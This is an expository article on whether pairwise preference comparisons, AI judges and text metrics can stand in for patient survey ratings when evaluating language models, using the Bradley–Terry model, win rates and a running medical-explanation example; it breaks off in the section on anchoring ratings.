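# Preference Comparisons as Substitutes for Human Survey Judgements in Training and Evaluating Language Models

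## What comparisons, text metrics and survey answers are

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two texts is better on a stated question, sometimes with a tie allowed. Companies that build language models collect many such judgements, from people and from other language models, to train a model towards the kind of text that wins and to rank finished models. They use comparisons partly because comparing is easy. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, points out that telling a good answer from a bad one takes far less effort than writing a good one.

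Developers often describe their results the way opinion researchers do, saying that users prefer the new model or that people find its answers clearer. These are claims about a population, which researchers usually support with a survey. Any cheaper measure used in place of the survey, such as a comparison, an AI model's verdict or a similarity formula, is a substitute. Some substitutes are probably good, but finding out which requires being clear about what the survey and each substitute measure.

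The running example is a developer who has built two versions of an assistant that explains medical test results to patients. For the same kidney blood test, version A writes three short sentences, while version B writes two paragraphs that include the normal range and the usual next steps. The developer wants to know how adult patients would answer the survey question "How clear was this explanation?" for each version, on a scale from 1 (not at all clear) to 5 (completely clear).

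Researchers have already asked patients similar questions and obtained the kind of number the developer wants. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) pooled 38 studies in which language models rewrote scan reports in plainer words. On 1-to-5 scales, patients and other lay readers rated their understanding of the original reports at 2.16 on average and of the rewritten ones at 4.04.

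### What makes an answer a survey judgement

A rating is a judgement of one text on a fixed scale, and anyone can give one. A survey judgement is an answer to a set question from a member of a defined population, collected so that the researcher can draw conclusions about the whole population. Effortmark's *Definitions chapter*, a companion page to a book on surveys, quotes survey methodologists' definition, which gives the purpose as "constructing quantitative descriptors of the attributes of a larger population".

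*Best Practices for Survey Research*, guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), describes what this requires. The researcher first defines the target population, here perhaps all adults who receive test results from one hospital group. The researcher then needs a sampling frame, the list from which to draw the sample. If the frame is a list of email addresses from the hospital's online portal, patients who get their results by post cannot be selected, however large the sample is. This gap between frame and population is called a coverage problem, and AAPOR's *Reassessing Survey Methods* (2023) treats it as one of the most important things to check. Finally, the researcher draws a sample from the frame, ideally at random.

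Everyone in the sample then gets the same question with the same response options. AAPOR advises asking about one concept at a time, so "How clear and helpful was this explanation?" would be a poor question because a patient who found version A clear but useless couldn't answer it accurately. The options should not overlap and should cover every reasonable reply.

The last step is weighting, which corrects for a sample whose makeup differs from the population's. Suppose people over 65 make up 30% of the patients but only 10% of those who answer. They give version A an average rating of 3.0, while everyone else gives it an average of 4.0. The unweighted average is 3.9. Weighting each group by its share of the patients lowers the average to 3.7.

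By the criteria in this list, the pooled radiology ratings fall between loose ratings and survey judgements. Alabed and colleagues found only eight studies that enrolled patients, with 330 patients in total. One of the eight recruited patients at random, three recruited them consecutively and four used convenience samples. Other lay readers were invited directly or, in one study, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Only two studies reported ethnicity, and four reported no demographics for their assessors. The 4.04 is good evidence about the readers who took part, but weaker evidence about patients in general.

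The review describes the rise from 2.16 to 4.04 as an 87% improvement, but the scale starts at 1, and measured from there the improvement is 162%. Neither percentage means much. Droba complained in the 1932 review *Methods For Measuring Attitudes* that nothing guarantees equal distances between the steps of such a scale. A difference in points is easier to defend, at least as a description of how people used the scale. In the ten studies where the same assessors rated both kinds of report, the difference was 2.00 points.

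Those assessors could compare the texts, though, because they saw both before they finished rating. In *Improving Patient Communication by Simplifying AI-Generated Dental Radiology Reports With ChatGPT*, each patient filled in a questionnaire about only one version, which is the cleaner way to collect ratings because patients can't compare the two. The developer's survey will also give each patient only one text, either A or B.

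### Comparisons, win rates and the Bradley–Terry model

To collect comparisons instead, the developer shows a patient both explanations of the same test result and asks which is clearer. The answer scale can vary. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* shows a five-point version that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point version, from the early work on Anthropic's Claude models, that has no tie option, so the rater must favour one answer. Lambert calls both Likert scales, a name survey researchers use for 1-to-5 agreement ratings. A paper that mentions "Likert scores" may therefore be reporting either ratings or comparisons.

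The simplest summary of many comparisons is the win rate, the share that one system wins against another, with ties usually counted as half a win. If version A wins 104 of 200 comparisons, loses 64 and ties 32, its win rate is (104 + 16) / 200, or 60%. This figure applies only to the two versions compared, and A's win rate against a third version might be 90% or 20%.

With more than two versions, people usually want one score for each instead of a table of win rates. The Bradley–Terry model supplies it. It gives each item a score s and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

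P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

If A's score is 0.4 higher than B's, A's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%. If their scores are equal, it is 50%. In practice, the analyst starts with the observed wins and losses and searches for the scores that make them most probable.

The model is useful because it can predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If A scores 0.4 above B, and B scores 0.4 above a third version, C, then A is 0.8 above C and should beat it about 69% of the time. If A in fact loses to C, one score per version does not describe how people are choosing, and more data will not fix that. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores alone cannot place any version on the developer's 1-to-5 scale.

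Paired comparisons and survey ratings both date back about a century. Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that one person judging the same two handwriting samples on different days will not always pick the same winner. If impressions of each sample vary around a typical value, the share of times one sample wins shows how far apart the two typical values are. Thurstone thought it safe to pool many people's judgements only if no faction among them had a peculiar liking or dislike for some feature of the samples. In 1932 Rensis Likert introduced the rating format named after him, usually with five options from strong agreement to strong disagreement. According to *The Likert-Type Scale*, he reported that its results compared well with those from Thurstone's scale. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. Bradley's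 later review, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the method's main uses. Later work on language models built on a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who had people compare short video clips of simulated robots and computer games and trained software on the choices.

### Reward models, AI judges and text metrics

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and training a language model takes an enormous number of judgements, so developers train a second model to supply them. This reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. As Lambert describes the training, the model scores both texts in a comparison, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between the scores into the probability that a person would prefer the text the human chose. The loss is minus the logarithm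 of that probability. If the reward model scores the chosen text 0.4 higher than the other, the loss is about 0.51; if it scores it 0.4 lower, the loss is about 0.91. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss across all the comparisons. Afterwards the model can score a text that no one has seen, and developers use those scores to train a language model or select its outputs. Although the scores look like ratings, the model learns them from comparisons rather than from ratings people gave. Even where annotators record how strongly they prefer a text, developers mostly keep only which text they preferred. Meta used the strength of preference to train the reward model for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

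An AI judge is a language model prompted, without further training, to compare or rate texts in place of a person. A widely copied prompt comes from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chat models. Its instructions are to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then name A, B or a tie. Clarity to a patient is not on that list, so a developer who borrows the prompt unintentionally changes the question. Judges also tend to favour whichever text comes first. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured an advantage of 8.6 percentage points. A common precaution is to run each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (2026) did this for 1,000 test cases with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. A model won only if the judge chose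 it in both orders, and a flipped verdict counted as a tie. A tie in such a table can therefore mean that the judge was inconsistent, not that a patient would find the two explanations equally clear.

Text metrics are older and much cheaper. A text metric is a formula or small model that scores a text by its similarity to a reference text, such as an explanation written by a doctor. BLEU, developed for machine translation, counts how many of the text's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalises texts that are too short. ROUGE, developed for summarisation, mostly counts how much of the reference appears in the text. Neither measures meaning. If the doctor wrote "Your kidney test is normal", the sentence "Your kidneys are working well" shares only one word with it, while "Your kidney test is not normal" contains all five. Embedding-based metrics such as BERTScore reduce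 this problem by turning each word in its context into a list of numbers and matching words whose lists are close, so that "normal" and "working well" can count as similar. Learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET use a small model trained to predict the scores that human raters gave to earlier texts.

*A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) sorts automatic methods by whether they take one text, a pair of texts, or a whole collection. Methods that take a collection give one score for all of version A's output, not a score for each explanation. The survey also treats the reference text as optional, and readability formulas, for example, don't use one. Alabed and colleagues report that rewriting CT reports lowered their Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which depends only on sentence length and syllables per word, by 6.2 school grades. In the pooled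 data, that drop went along with better ratings from lay readers, but the formula would give an explanation the same grade if its sentences were shuffled.

### Changing the question and changing the answerer

When a developer replaces the patient survey with one of these measures, the question can change from "how clear is this?" to "which is clearer?" The answers can also come from paid annotators, an AI judge or a formula instead of a sample of patients.

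| Who or what answers | Rates one version from 1 to 5 | Chooses between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of adult patients | The survey judgement itself | Question changes |
| Paid annotators | Answerer changes | Both change |
| AI judge | Answerer changes | Both change |
| Text metric | Both change, since a formula never receives the question | Both change |

Most practical substitutes make both changes. The changes are still worth examining separately, because evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

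Anand shows how much the results from AI judges can depend on how the question is asked. When judges gave scores from 0 to 5, they disagreed about which systems deserved high scores, and adding test questions could not average the disagreement away. On MT-Bench questions, a single current judge could reach a reliability of at most about 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect, however many questions it scored. When judges instead chose between two answers, shown in both orders, the limit rose to 0.986 in a run with 11 systems. This is a strong argument for asking AI judges to compare answers, but it does not show that patients would rank the systems the same way, since a judge can be very consistent about something patients don't care about.

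People's ratings of separate texts also don't determine how often one text would win a direct comparison. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* reports two randomised experiments in which some participants read a standard explanation of a health app, others read an AI-simplified one, and both groups rated clarity from 0 to 4. The simplified text was rated higher, with an effect size of about 0.11 in each experiment. This means that a random reader of the simplified text gave a higher rating than a random reader of the standard one about 55% or 56% of the time, counting ties as half. No participant compared the two texts, and if each had seen both side by side, the simplified one might have won 55% of the time or 80%.

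Replacing human respondents with a language model can also give misleading results, even when the question stays the same. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025) compared real people's answers with those of a language model simulating patients. Both rated how hard a hospital discharge instruction was to understand. For one long document, 30% of the people chose one of the two most difficult ratings, but the model never did. A developer who relied on the simulated patients would have missed the readers who most needed a clearer text.

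Studies that change both the raters and the questions are harder to interpret. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people score the same AI answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum, all on 1-to-5 scales. The physicians scored qualities such as accuracy and completeness, while the lay people scored ease of understanding and trustworthiness. This division made sense for the study's purpose, but if the two sets of scores diverged, readers could not tell whether the cause was who did the scoring or which qualities they scored.

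When a survey has to change its wording, AAPOR recommends a split-ballot experiment, in which some respondents get the old version and some the new, with everything else kept as similar as possible. The developer can use the same method to measure the effect of changing the question from a rating to a comparison. One random group of patients rates a single version and another compares A with B, so any disagreement beyond sampling error comes from the question. If annotators or an AI judge also compare A with B, the difference between their answers and the second group's shows the effect of changing who answers.

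If the AI judge's win rate is checked directly against patients' ratings, skipping the middle step, a match could be luck. Seeing both versions might shift patients' choices towards B because its extra detail stands out next to A. The AI judge's training may already cover what a kidney test measures, which might shift its choices back towards A. The two errors would cancel for this pair of versions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel for the next pair.

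## Which survey results comparisons can recover

Before collecting data, the developer should write down the kind of result the survey would have produced. "Patients find version A clearer" could mean that A has the higher average rating, that it leads by some number of points, or that most patients are satisfied with it. The developer might also want to know how divided patients are, what patients over 65 think, or whether the explanations have become clearer since last year. Comparisons can supply some of these results, but collecting more comparisons does not help with the others.

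Comparisons directly supply one survey result, the share of patients who find A clearer than B. If a random sample of patients makes the comparisons, the win rate estimates that share without any assumption about ratings. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that a form of win rate is the only way to score a model from comparison data alone. Their proof requires that a text score higher when people choose it more often, and that each comparison count in proportion to how often its prompt and texts occur. Problems arise when the developer tries to infer ratings from the win rate.

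The examples below use a 7-point version of the clarity question, to leave room for larger gaps.

### Levels and changes over time

Suppose three of five patients give explanation A a 7 and explanation B a 6, while the other two give A a 5 and B a 6. A wins 60% of comparisons, and the average ratings are 6.2 and 6.0. If every rating were four points lower, A would still win 60%, but the averages would be 2.2 and 2.0. The developer can't tell from the comparisons alone whether patients understood both explanations well or neither.

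Adding 100 to every score in a Bradley–Terry model leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, therefore describe the scores as determined only up to a constant shift. Analysts choose the constant by convention. For instance, *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) sets each person's average score to zero, which changes no ranking. A score in such a model, even a score of zero, therefore does not show whether anyone liked the text.

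Comparisons record only the order of a person's ratings, which some researchers count as an advantage. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) gives the example of one person who rates three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10 and another who rates them 7, 8 and 9. Both would make identical comparisons. This is useful if the two people merely use the scale differently, but if the second person really enjoyed all three films, the comparisons lose what a satisfaction survey is meant to measure.

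The constant added to a reward model's scores can also vary from prompt to prompt, because raters normally compare answers to the same prompt. Adding 3 to the score of every kidney-test explanation would not contradict any of the training comparisons. So a higher score for a kidney-test explanation than for a thyroid-test explanation is weak evidence that patients would find it clearer.

Comparisons can also miss change over time. If both versions' ratings fall by a point between spring and autumn, perhaps because the hospital has started sending out more complicated results, the win rate between them can stay at 60%. Fitting each season's comparisons separately gives two sets of scores with unrelated zero points. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, points out that scores are comparable only between items that comparisons connect. The developer can connect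 the seasons by having patients compare the spring and autumn versions, either directly or each against the same third text. This would show whether patients prefer the newer version, but satisfaction could still have fallen. To measure that change, or any level of satisfaction, the developer needs some ratings, and even a few texts with known ratings can help restore the scale.

### Which version is higher, and by how much

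Now suppose three patients rate A 5 and B 4, and two rate A 1 and B 6. A again wins 60% of comparisons, but its average rating is 3.4 and B's is 4.8. Three patients slightly prefer A and two find it close to useless, but each choice counts equally toward the win rate. A developer who chose A for its win rate would release the version that patients rated 1.4 points lower on average.

Comparisons also don't recover the size of the gap. The Bradley–Terry model turns any 60% win rate into a score difference of about 0.4, which corresponded to a 0.2-point lead for A in the earlier example but corresponds to a 1.4-point deficit here.

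*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that comparisons can, under some conditions, recover at least the order of texts' average ratings. The standard fit recovers this order if individual ratings' departures from each text's average are independent and follow the same distribution for every text, and some mild further conditions hold. The assumption about departures seems plausible for two explanations that differ by a few words. It is less plausible when A is three short sentences and B is two paragraphs, since patients who want detail may dislike A and like B for the same reason. The paper also proves that no method can recover the order of the averages in every case, even from unlimited comparisons.

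Win rates contain some information about the intensity of preferences if people choose less consistently when their preferences are weak. For example, patients who slightly prefer A might choose it only 60% of the time, while patients who strongly prefer B choose it almost every time. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that choices work like this. With enough repeated answers from one person, an analyst could then recover that person's scores up to a constant. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that the same does not hold for single answers pooled from many people.

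Their argument starts with how much each person likes each text, on a scale from 0 to 1. A number β sets how reliably people choose the text they like more. At β = 5, someone who likes one text at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time. Suppose about 20% of patients like A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 80% like A at 0 and B at 0.1. The large group's weak preference offsets the small group's strong one, so A wins 50% of comparisons, even though the average liking is 0.20 for A and 0.08 for B. If A is compared with several texts that each group likes as much as B, every win rate is 50%, and the comparisons don't show that A has the highest average.

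Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion, which is the best achievable average liking divided by the average that a method achieves. When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

once there are many texts to choose from. This is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.5 at β = 5. More consistent raters therefore make the worst case worse, because their choices carry less trace of how strongly they feel.

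In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) studied how much this matters with real judgements. In their example, one answer corrects a spelling mistake and another corrects dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer each corrected answer to the original, so both corrections win close to 100% of comparisons. To measure how much better the preferred answer was, they had five labellers state how much they would pay for it in each of more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer.

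In one experiment, Whitfill and Slocum used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and training on choices alone did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. No money changed hands, and real models handle far more than three prompts. Still, the result suggests that training on choices alone usually ranks models correctly but makes errors often enough to matter.

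### The spread of opinion and the views of subgroups

A 50% win rate can come from different populations. Every patient might be torn and answer differently from one day to the next. Half might always prefer A and the other half always B. Or nobody might see a difference, but the form forces them to choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases.

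With two small additions, comparisons can measure both indifference and lasting disagreement. A "no difference" option measures indifference. Asking some patients the same question twice measures lasting disagreement, which is twice the difference between how often two different patients disagree and how often one patient's two answers differ. If those rates are 50% and 10%, lasting disagreement is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the population is split. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on simulated data. Asking twice also assumes that patients don't simply remember their first answer, so some delay between the questions seems wise. Both methods describe only preferences between A and B. Finding out whether ratings of A itself bunch around 4 or divide between 1 and 7 requires asking for ratings.

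To recover a subgroup's view, the developer has to record who made each comparison. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so pooled comparisons teach the chatbot to mention it less. Low-income students lose far more from this than the others gain. Labelling each comparison by the user's income would reveal the minority's preference. Reweighting the groups to match the population might not be enough, because the majority's preference could still prevail.

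Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) tested the value of group labels in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They turned the ratings into one simulated choice per person, then compared a method that learns what to serve each group with one that learns a single mix of coffees for everyone. For the worst-served of six overlapping groups, the distortion (lower is better) was 1.08 with group labels and 1.28 without. Serving the four coffees equally often, with no preference data, gave 1.12, which was better for that group than the single learned mix.

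Apart from ties, each person's choices in this test matched their ratings perfectly. The theoretical worst case then has no upper limit, so 1.28 is mild. This may be partly because the coffees were close in quality, as the 1.12 for an equal mix suggests.

### Cycles, and what a single score recovers

With three or more versions, the win rates can contradict one another even if every patient is consistent. Suppose three patients rate versions A, B and C as follows.

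| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Patient 2 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Patient 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 4.3 | 5.3 | 4.0 |

Two out of three patients prefer version A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A, so the preferences form a cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results gives all three versions the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although the preferred version in each pair actually wins 67% of the time. Average ratings can't form a cycle, and here B has the highest average by a full point.

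The Bradley–Terry model rules out much more than cycles, because it also predicts the size of each win rate. If it predicts that A beats C 69% of the time and the true figure is 55%, the model is wrong even if there is no cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes a model that can reproduce cycles because it represents each text by several numbers. That model should predict choices better where cycles are real, but it doesn't provide the single score that a developer would use to rank versions.

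Developers mostly keep the single score, so its meaning matters when people differ. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) show in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that, for one annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry rule, the score recovers, up to a constant, the logarithm of the weight that the annotator implicitly gives each text. They warn that this interpretation can fail for annotators with diverse viewpoints.

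Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for a mixed population, the standard fit ranks texts by Borda count, a voting rule. A text's Borda count is its average win rate against the other texts in the pool, or equivalently the share of those texts that a person likes less, averaged across people. The result assumes that every pair is equally likely to be compared.

The ranking of two texts therefore depends on which other texts are compared with them. In the example of the five patients, three rate A 5 and B 4, and two rate A 1 and B 6. If we add a version C that the three rate 2 and the two rate 3, A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. The fit now ranks B above A, as the average ratings do, although A still wins the direct comparison. If every patient had rated C 7 instead, C would beat both versions every time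 and A would stay ahead of B. In a survey where each patient reads one text, adding C would change neither A's average nor B's.

Pukdee and colleagues extend the analysis to cases where some pairs are compared more often than others. When the Bradley–Terry model does not hold, fitting it gives the scores whose predicted win rates are closest to the real ones, with frequent pairs counting for more. If nearly all the comparisons in the example were between A and B, A would again come out ahead. Gölz and colleagues raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' votes, because it deliberately compares new and highly ranked models more often. Developers who report Bradley–Terry scores should therefore also report how often people compared each pair.

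Raters can also be answering different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. Combining the two kinds of choice produced a score that measured neither quality well. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the model trained only on harmlessness choices scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, compared with 25% for the model trained on both.

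### The argument from voting theory

The losses described so far come mostly from disagreement between people. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show that similar losses can occur even when there is a single standard of quality and a judge applies it perfectly. They assume that a language model has a fixed set of answering strategies, such as replying directly or checking its work, and that training changes only which strategy it uses for each request. For each request, the strategies can be ranked by the quality of the answers they would produce, so a request is like a voter with a ranking of candidates.

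Their simplest example has three requests and three strategies. The model can't tell the requests apart, so it must use one strategy for all of them. With illustrative scores, strategy A scores 1, C scores 0.9 and B scores 0 on each of two requests. On the third, B scores 1, C scores 0.8 and A scores 0. C is never the best choice for any request, but its total is the highest at 2.6, against 2 for A and 1 for B. Borda count picks A, which ranks first on two of the three requests.

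The general theorem covers any starting model and any training method that sees only rankings. For each such combination, some set of quality scores makes the trained model fall short of the best reachable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, even with unlimited, error-free rankings. The proof sorts requests into groups that every trainable version of the model handles almost alike, then assigns quality scores that make different groups need different strategies.

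How far this applies in practice depends on the assumptions. The theorem shows that a bad set of quality scores exists, but not how often one comes up. The coffee ratings and the willingness-to-pay experiment both suggest losses much smaller than the worst case, though neither involved a model with many strategies.

The theorem also assumes that choices contain no noise, but noise can carry information about intensity. Zhao and colleagues reply that whether it does depends on the kind of noise. If a text's chance of winning is its quality divided by the sum of both texts' qualities, the worst-case loss still grows with the number of strategies. A developer rarely knows which rule people follow, so relying on noise to recover intensity would be risky.

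The assumption that a model cannot match every request to its ideal strategy looks realistic, at least for the case Zhao and colleagues examined. Models trained to reason often recheck their work unnecessarily, apparently because they can't predict when rechecking will help. For 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, Zhao and colleagues paired two correct answers, one with unnecessary rechecking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, used in place of a human annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Training on such choices would discourage rechecking, which helps on harder questions. The experiment did not test whether people choose the same way.

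Finally, the theorem assumes that rankings are the only data, and this is the easiest assumption to change. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting-theory result that a small number of ratings keeps the loss within a constant factor. The number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. They also suggest telling judges to declare a tie unless one text is much better. In the five-patient example, the three one-point preferences for A would become ties, and B would win 70% of comparisons. The instruction works here because all the weak preferences favor A, but it would not show how clear patients found either version.

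### The least data for each result

In the table, "comparisons" means comparisons made by a sample of the target population.

| Survey result wanted | Least data that can support it |
|---|---|
| Share of patients who find A clearer than B | Comparisons of A and B |
| Which version has the higher average rating | Comparisons, if people's departures from the average are independent and similarly distributed for both versions; otherwise ratings of both |
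| How many points higher | Ratings of both versions, at least from a subsample |
| Average level of clarity or satisfaction | Ratings of that version |
| How divided patients are between A and B | Comparisons with a "no difference" option, plus repeat questions to some patients |
| How widely ratings of one version vary | Individual ratings of that version |
| Which version a subgroup prefers | Comparisons labelled by group, with enough people from the subgroup |
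| How clear a subgroup finds one version | Ratings from that subgroup |
| Whether patients prefer the new version to the old one | Comparisons of new with old; comparisons of each with the same third text also work if the Bradley–Terry model holds |
| Whether satisfaction has changed since last year | The same rating question, put to comparable samples in both years |

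## Whether people's comparisons match their own ratings

A win rate can be worked out from ratings only if people who rate A above B also choose A when they see both. But a patient might give the three-sentence explanation a 4 and the two-paragraph one a 3, then choose the longer one when shown both. If many patients do this, it is another reason that win rates and average ratings can favour different versions.

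Most published studies of the two formats change something besides the question, so their headline figures need some unpacking.

### Disagreement on 500 pairs of answers

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports an early test of whether ratings and comparisons agree. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Some rated single answers from 1 to 7, while others saw two answers to the same instruction and picked the better one or called them equal. Four people judged each item, and the analysis combined three of their verdicts. The researchers turned the ratings into choices, so that a 5 beats a 4 and two 5s tie. These choices differed from the direct comparisons on 59.4% of 500 pairs.

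That sounds as if the two formats contradict each other more often than not. The full breakdown is less dramatic.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first answer | Comparison: second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first answer higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second answer higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and comparisons gave opposite winners for only 14.2% of pairs (7.8% plus 6.4%). For another 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. When both gave a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

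Some of the ties come from the forms. About 80% of the answers scored above the middle of the scale, and people gave many of them a 7, which leaves little room to separate a good answer from a better one. Bansal and colleagues rounded the average of three ratings to a whole number when they measured agreement between raters. If they did the same here, averages of 5.7 and 6.3 would both become 6 and count as a tie. On the comparison form, by contrast, people were instructed to use the "equal" option sparingly.

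Even so, 66% agreement is not far above the 50% that coin flips would give. When ties count as verdicts, agreement is 40.6%, also not far above the 33% or so expected from two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same overall shares of ties and wins.

But people using the same format don't agree much either. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's choice with the combined choice of the other three, giving half a point when only one of the two verdicts was a tie. Agreement was 62.7%, and scoring the table above by the same rule gives 63.1%. So verdicts from the two formats differed about as much as the fourth person's did from the other three's. The format probably has some effect, since two panels of three should agree more than a panel and a single person, but the effect is much smaller than 59% suggests.

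The study can't isolate that effect because 13 workers supplied the ratings and a different 13 supplied the comparisons, so no worker's comparisons could be checked against their own ratings.

Bansal and colleagues also asked whether the feedback format changes which model looks best. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each instruction. People then judged the picks against a stronger model's answers on 553 instructions. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained model's picks won 11.2 percentage points more often than ordinary Alpaca answers, and the ratings-trained model's picks won 5.3 points more often. When people rated answers instead, the ratings-trained model's picks did better, with a gain of 5.0 points compared with 4.3 for the comparison-trained model's.

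So each format favoured the model trained on that format. But the 0.7-point gap on ratings, from 553 instructions, is well within sampling error, so it is safer to say that comparisons favoured the comparison-trained model and ratings showed no clear difference. In both formats, picking the best of 64 answers helped. The reversal was clearer in a further run with a different reward model and GPT-3.5-Turbo as the evaluator, where the ratings-trained model led by 47.7% to 42.0% on ratings but trailed by 43.9% to 47.3% on comparisons. In that run, one AI model supplied both the training data and the evaluations, so its own tendencies in each format could explain the pattern.

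I would still take the warning seriously, because a developer who trains a model on comparisons and then reports its win rate has tested it in the format most likely to make it look better than it is.

### The same people answering both ways

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes data in which the same annotators rated each of two answers to a prompt on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much, with no option for a tie. After the researchers combined several annotators' judgements, the difference between the two answers' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the stated preference.

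This agreement is much closer than what Bansal and colleagues found, but the design encourages it. The annotators rated both answers side by side and chose between them immediately afterwards, so a choice that contradicted the ratings would have looked like a mistake. The guidelines for a successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), even include an instruction that the strength of a preference should follow the difference in helpfulness ratings, so a high correlation there would mostly show that annotators followed the guidelines.

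In 45.5% of the pairs whose answers were rated equally, the combined verdict still favoured one answer. A five-point scale evidently does not capture differences that people can see when asked to choose. Wang and colleagues also report that, in early experiments, preferences derived from ratings were worse for training a reward model than preferences people had stated directly.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, properly separated rating from comparing, although they studied paintings instead of texts. They recruited 15 specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, and gave each panel 50 paintings. Every expert rated each painting from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, the same experts compared pairs of the same paintings on the same five qualities, with ties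 allowed. Each panel covered 612 of its 1,225 possible pairs. The experts gave 3,750 ratings and made 45,900 comparisons in total.

The researchers built one ranking from each expert's ratings and another from the same expert's comparisons, then measured how well the experts in a panel agreed. Their main measure was Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality.

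Coarse use of the rating scale probably explains part of the difference. The share of an expert's scores that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Someone who gives almost every painting a 1 or a 5 sorts the 50 paintings into little more than two groups, whereas comparisons force finer distinctions. All the experts also rated the paintings before comparing them, so they knew the paintings better by the time they made the comparisons.

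The comparisons also took more expert time, about 108 hours against about 7 for the ratings. One expert's comparisons, which took roughly 7 hours, produced a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the full panel's. Three experts' ratings, which took about 1.4 hours in total, reached 0.91. These two figures aren't strictly comparable, because each ranking was checked against the full panel's ranking in the same format, and the panel included the experts being checked. Still, if the developer had a fixed budget and 50 explanations to rank, the painting study would not be a good reason to spend it all on comparisons.

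More agreement between experts also doesn't show that their comparisons match their ratings. Seeing two paintings together might draw every expert's eye to the same difference in colour. The experts would then agree more, even if colour mattered less to them when they rated each painting on its own.

### Using agreed ratings as anchors

The comparisons still couldn't show whether a painting deserved a 2 or a 4, so Zhao, Lin and colleagues used some of the ratings to fix the scale. For each genre and quality, they chose up to two paintings as anchors at each of the levels 2, 3 and 4, picking those on which the experts' ratings agreed most.

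They then scored all the paintings from the comparisons with Elo, the chess-rating method. Each comparison raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and a surprising result moves them further. After every pass through the data, they moved each anchor's score 15% of the way back towards a value that matched its rating. Finally they converted each score q into a rating between 1 and 5:

rating = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(a·q + b)))

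The numbers a and b are whatever makes the anchors come out closest to their known ratings.
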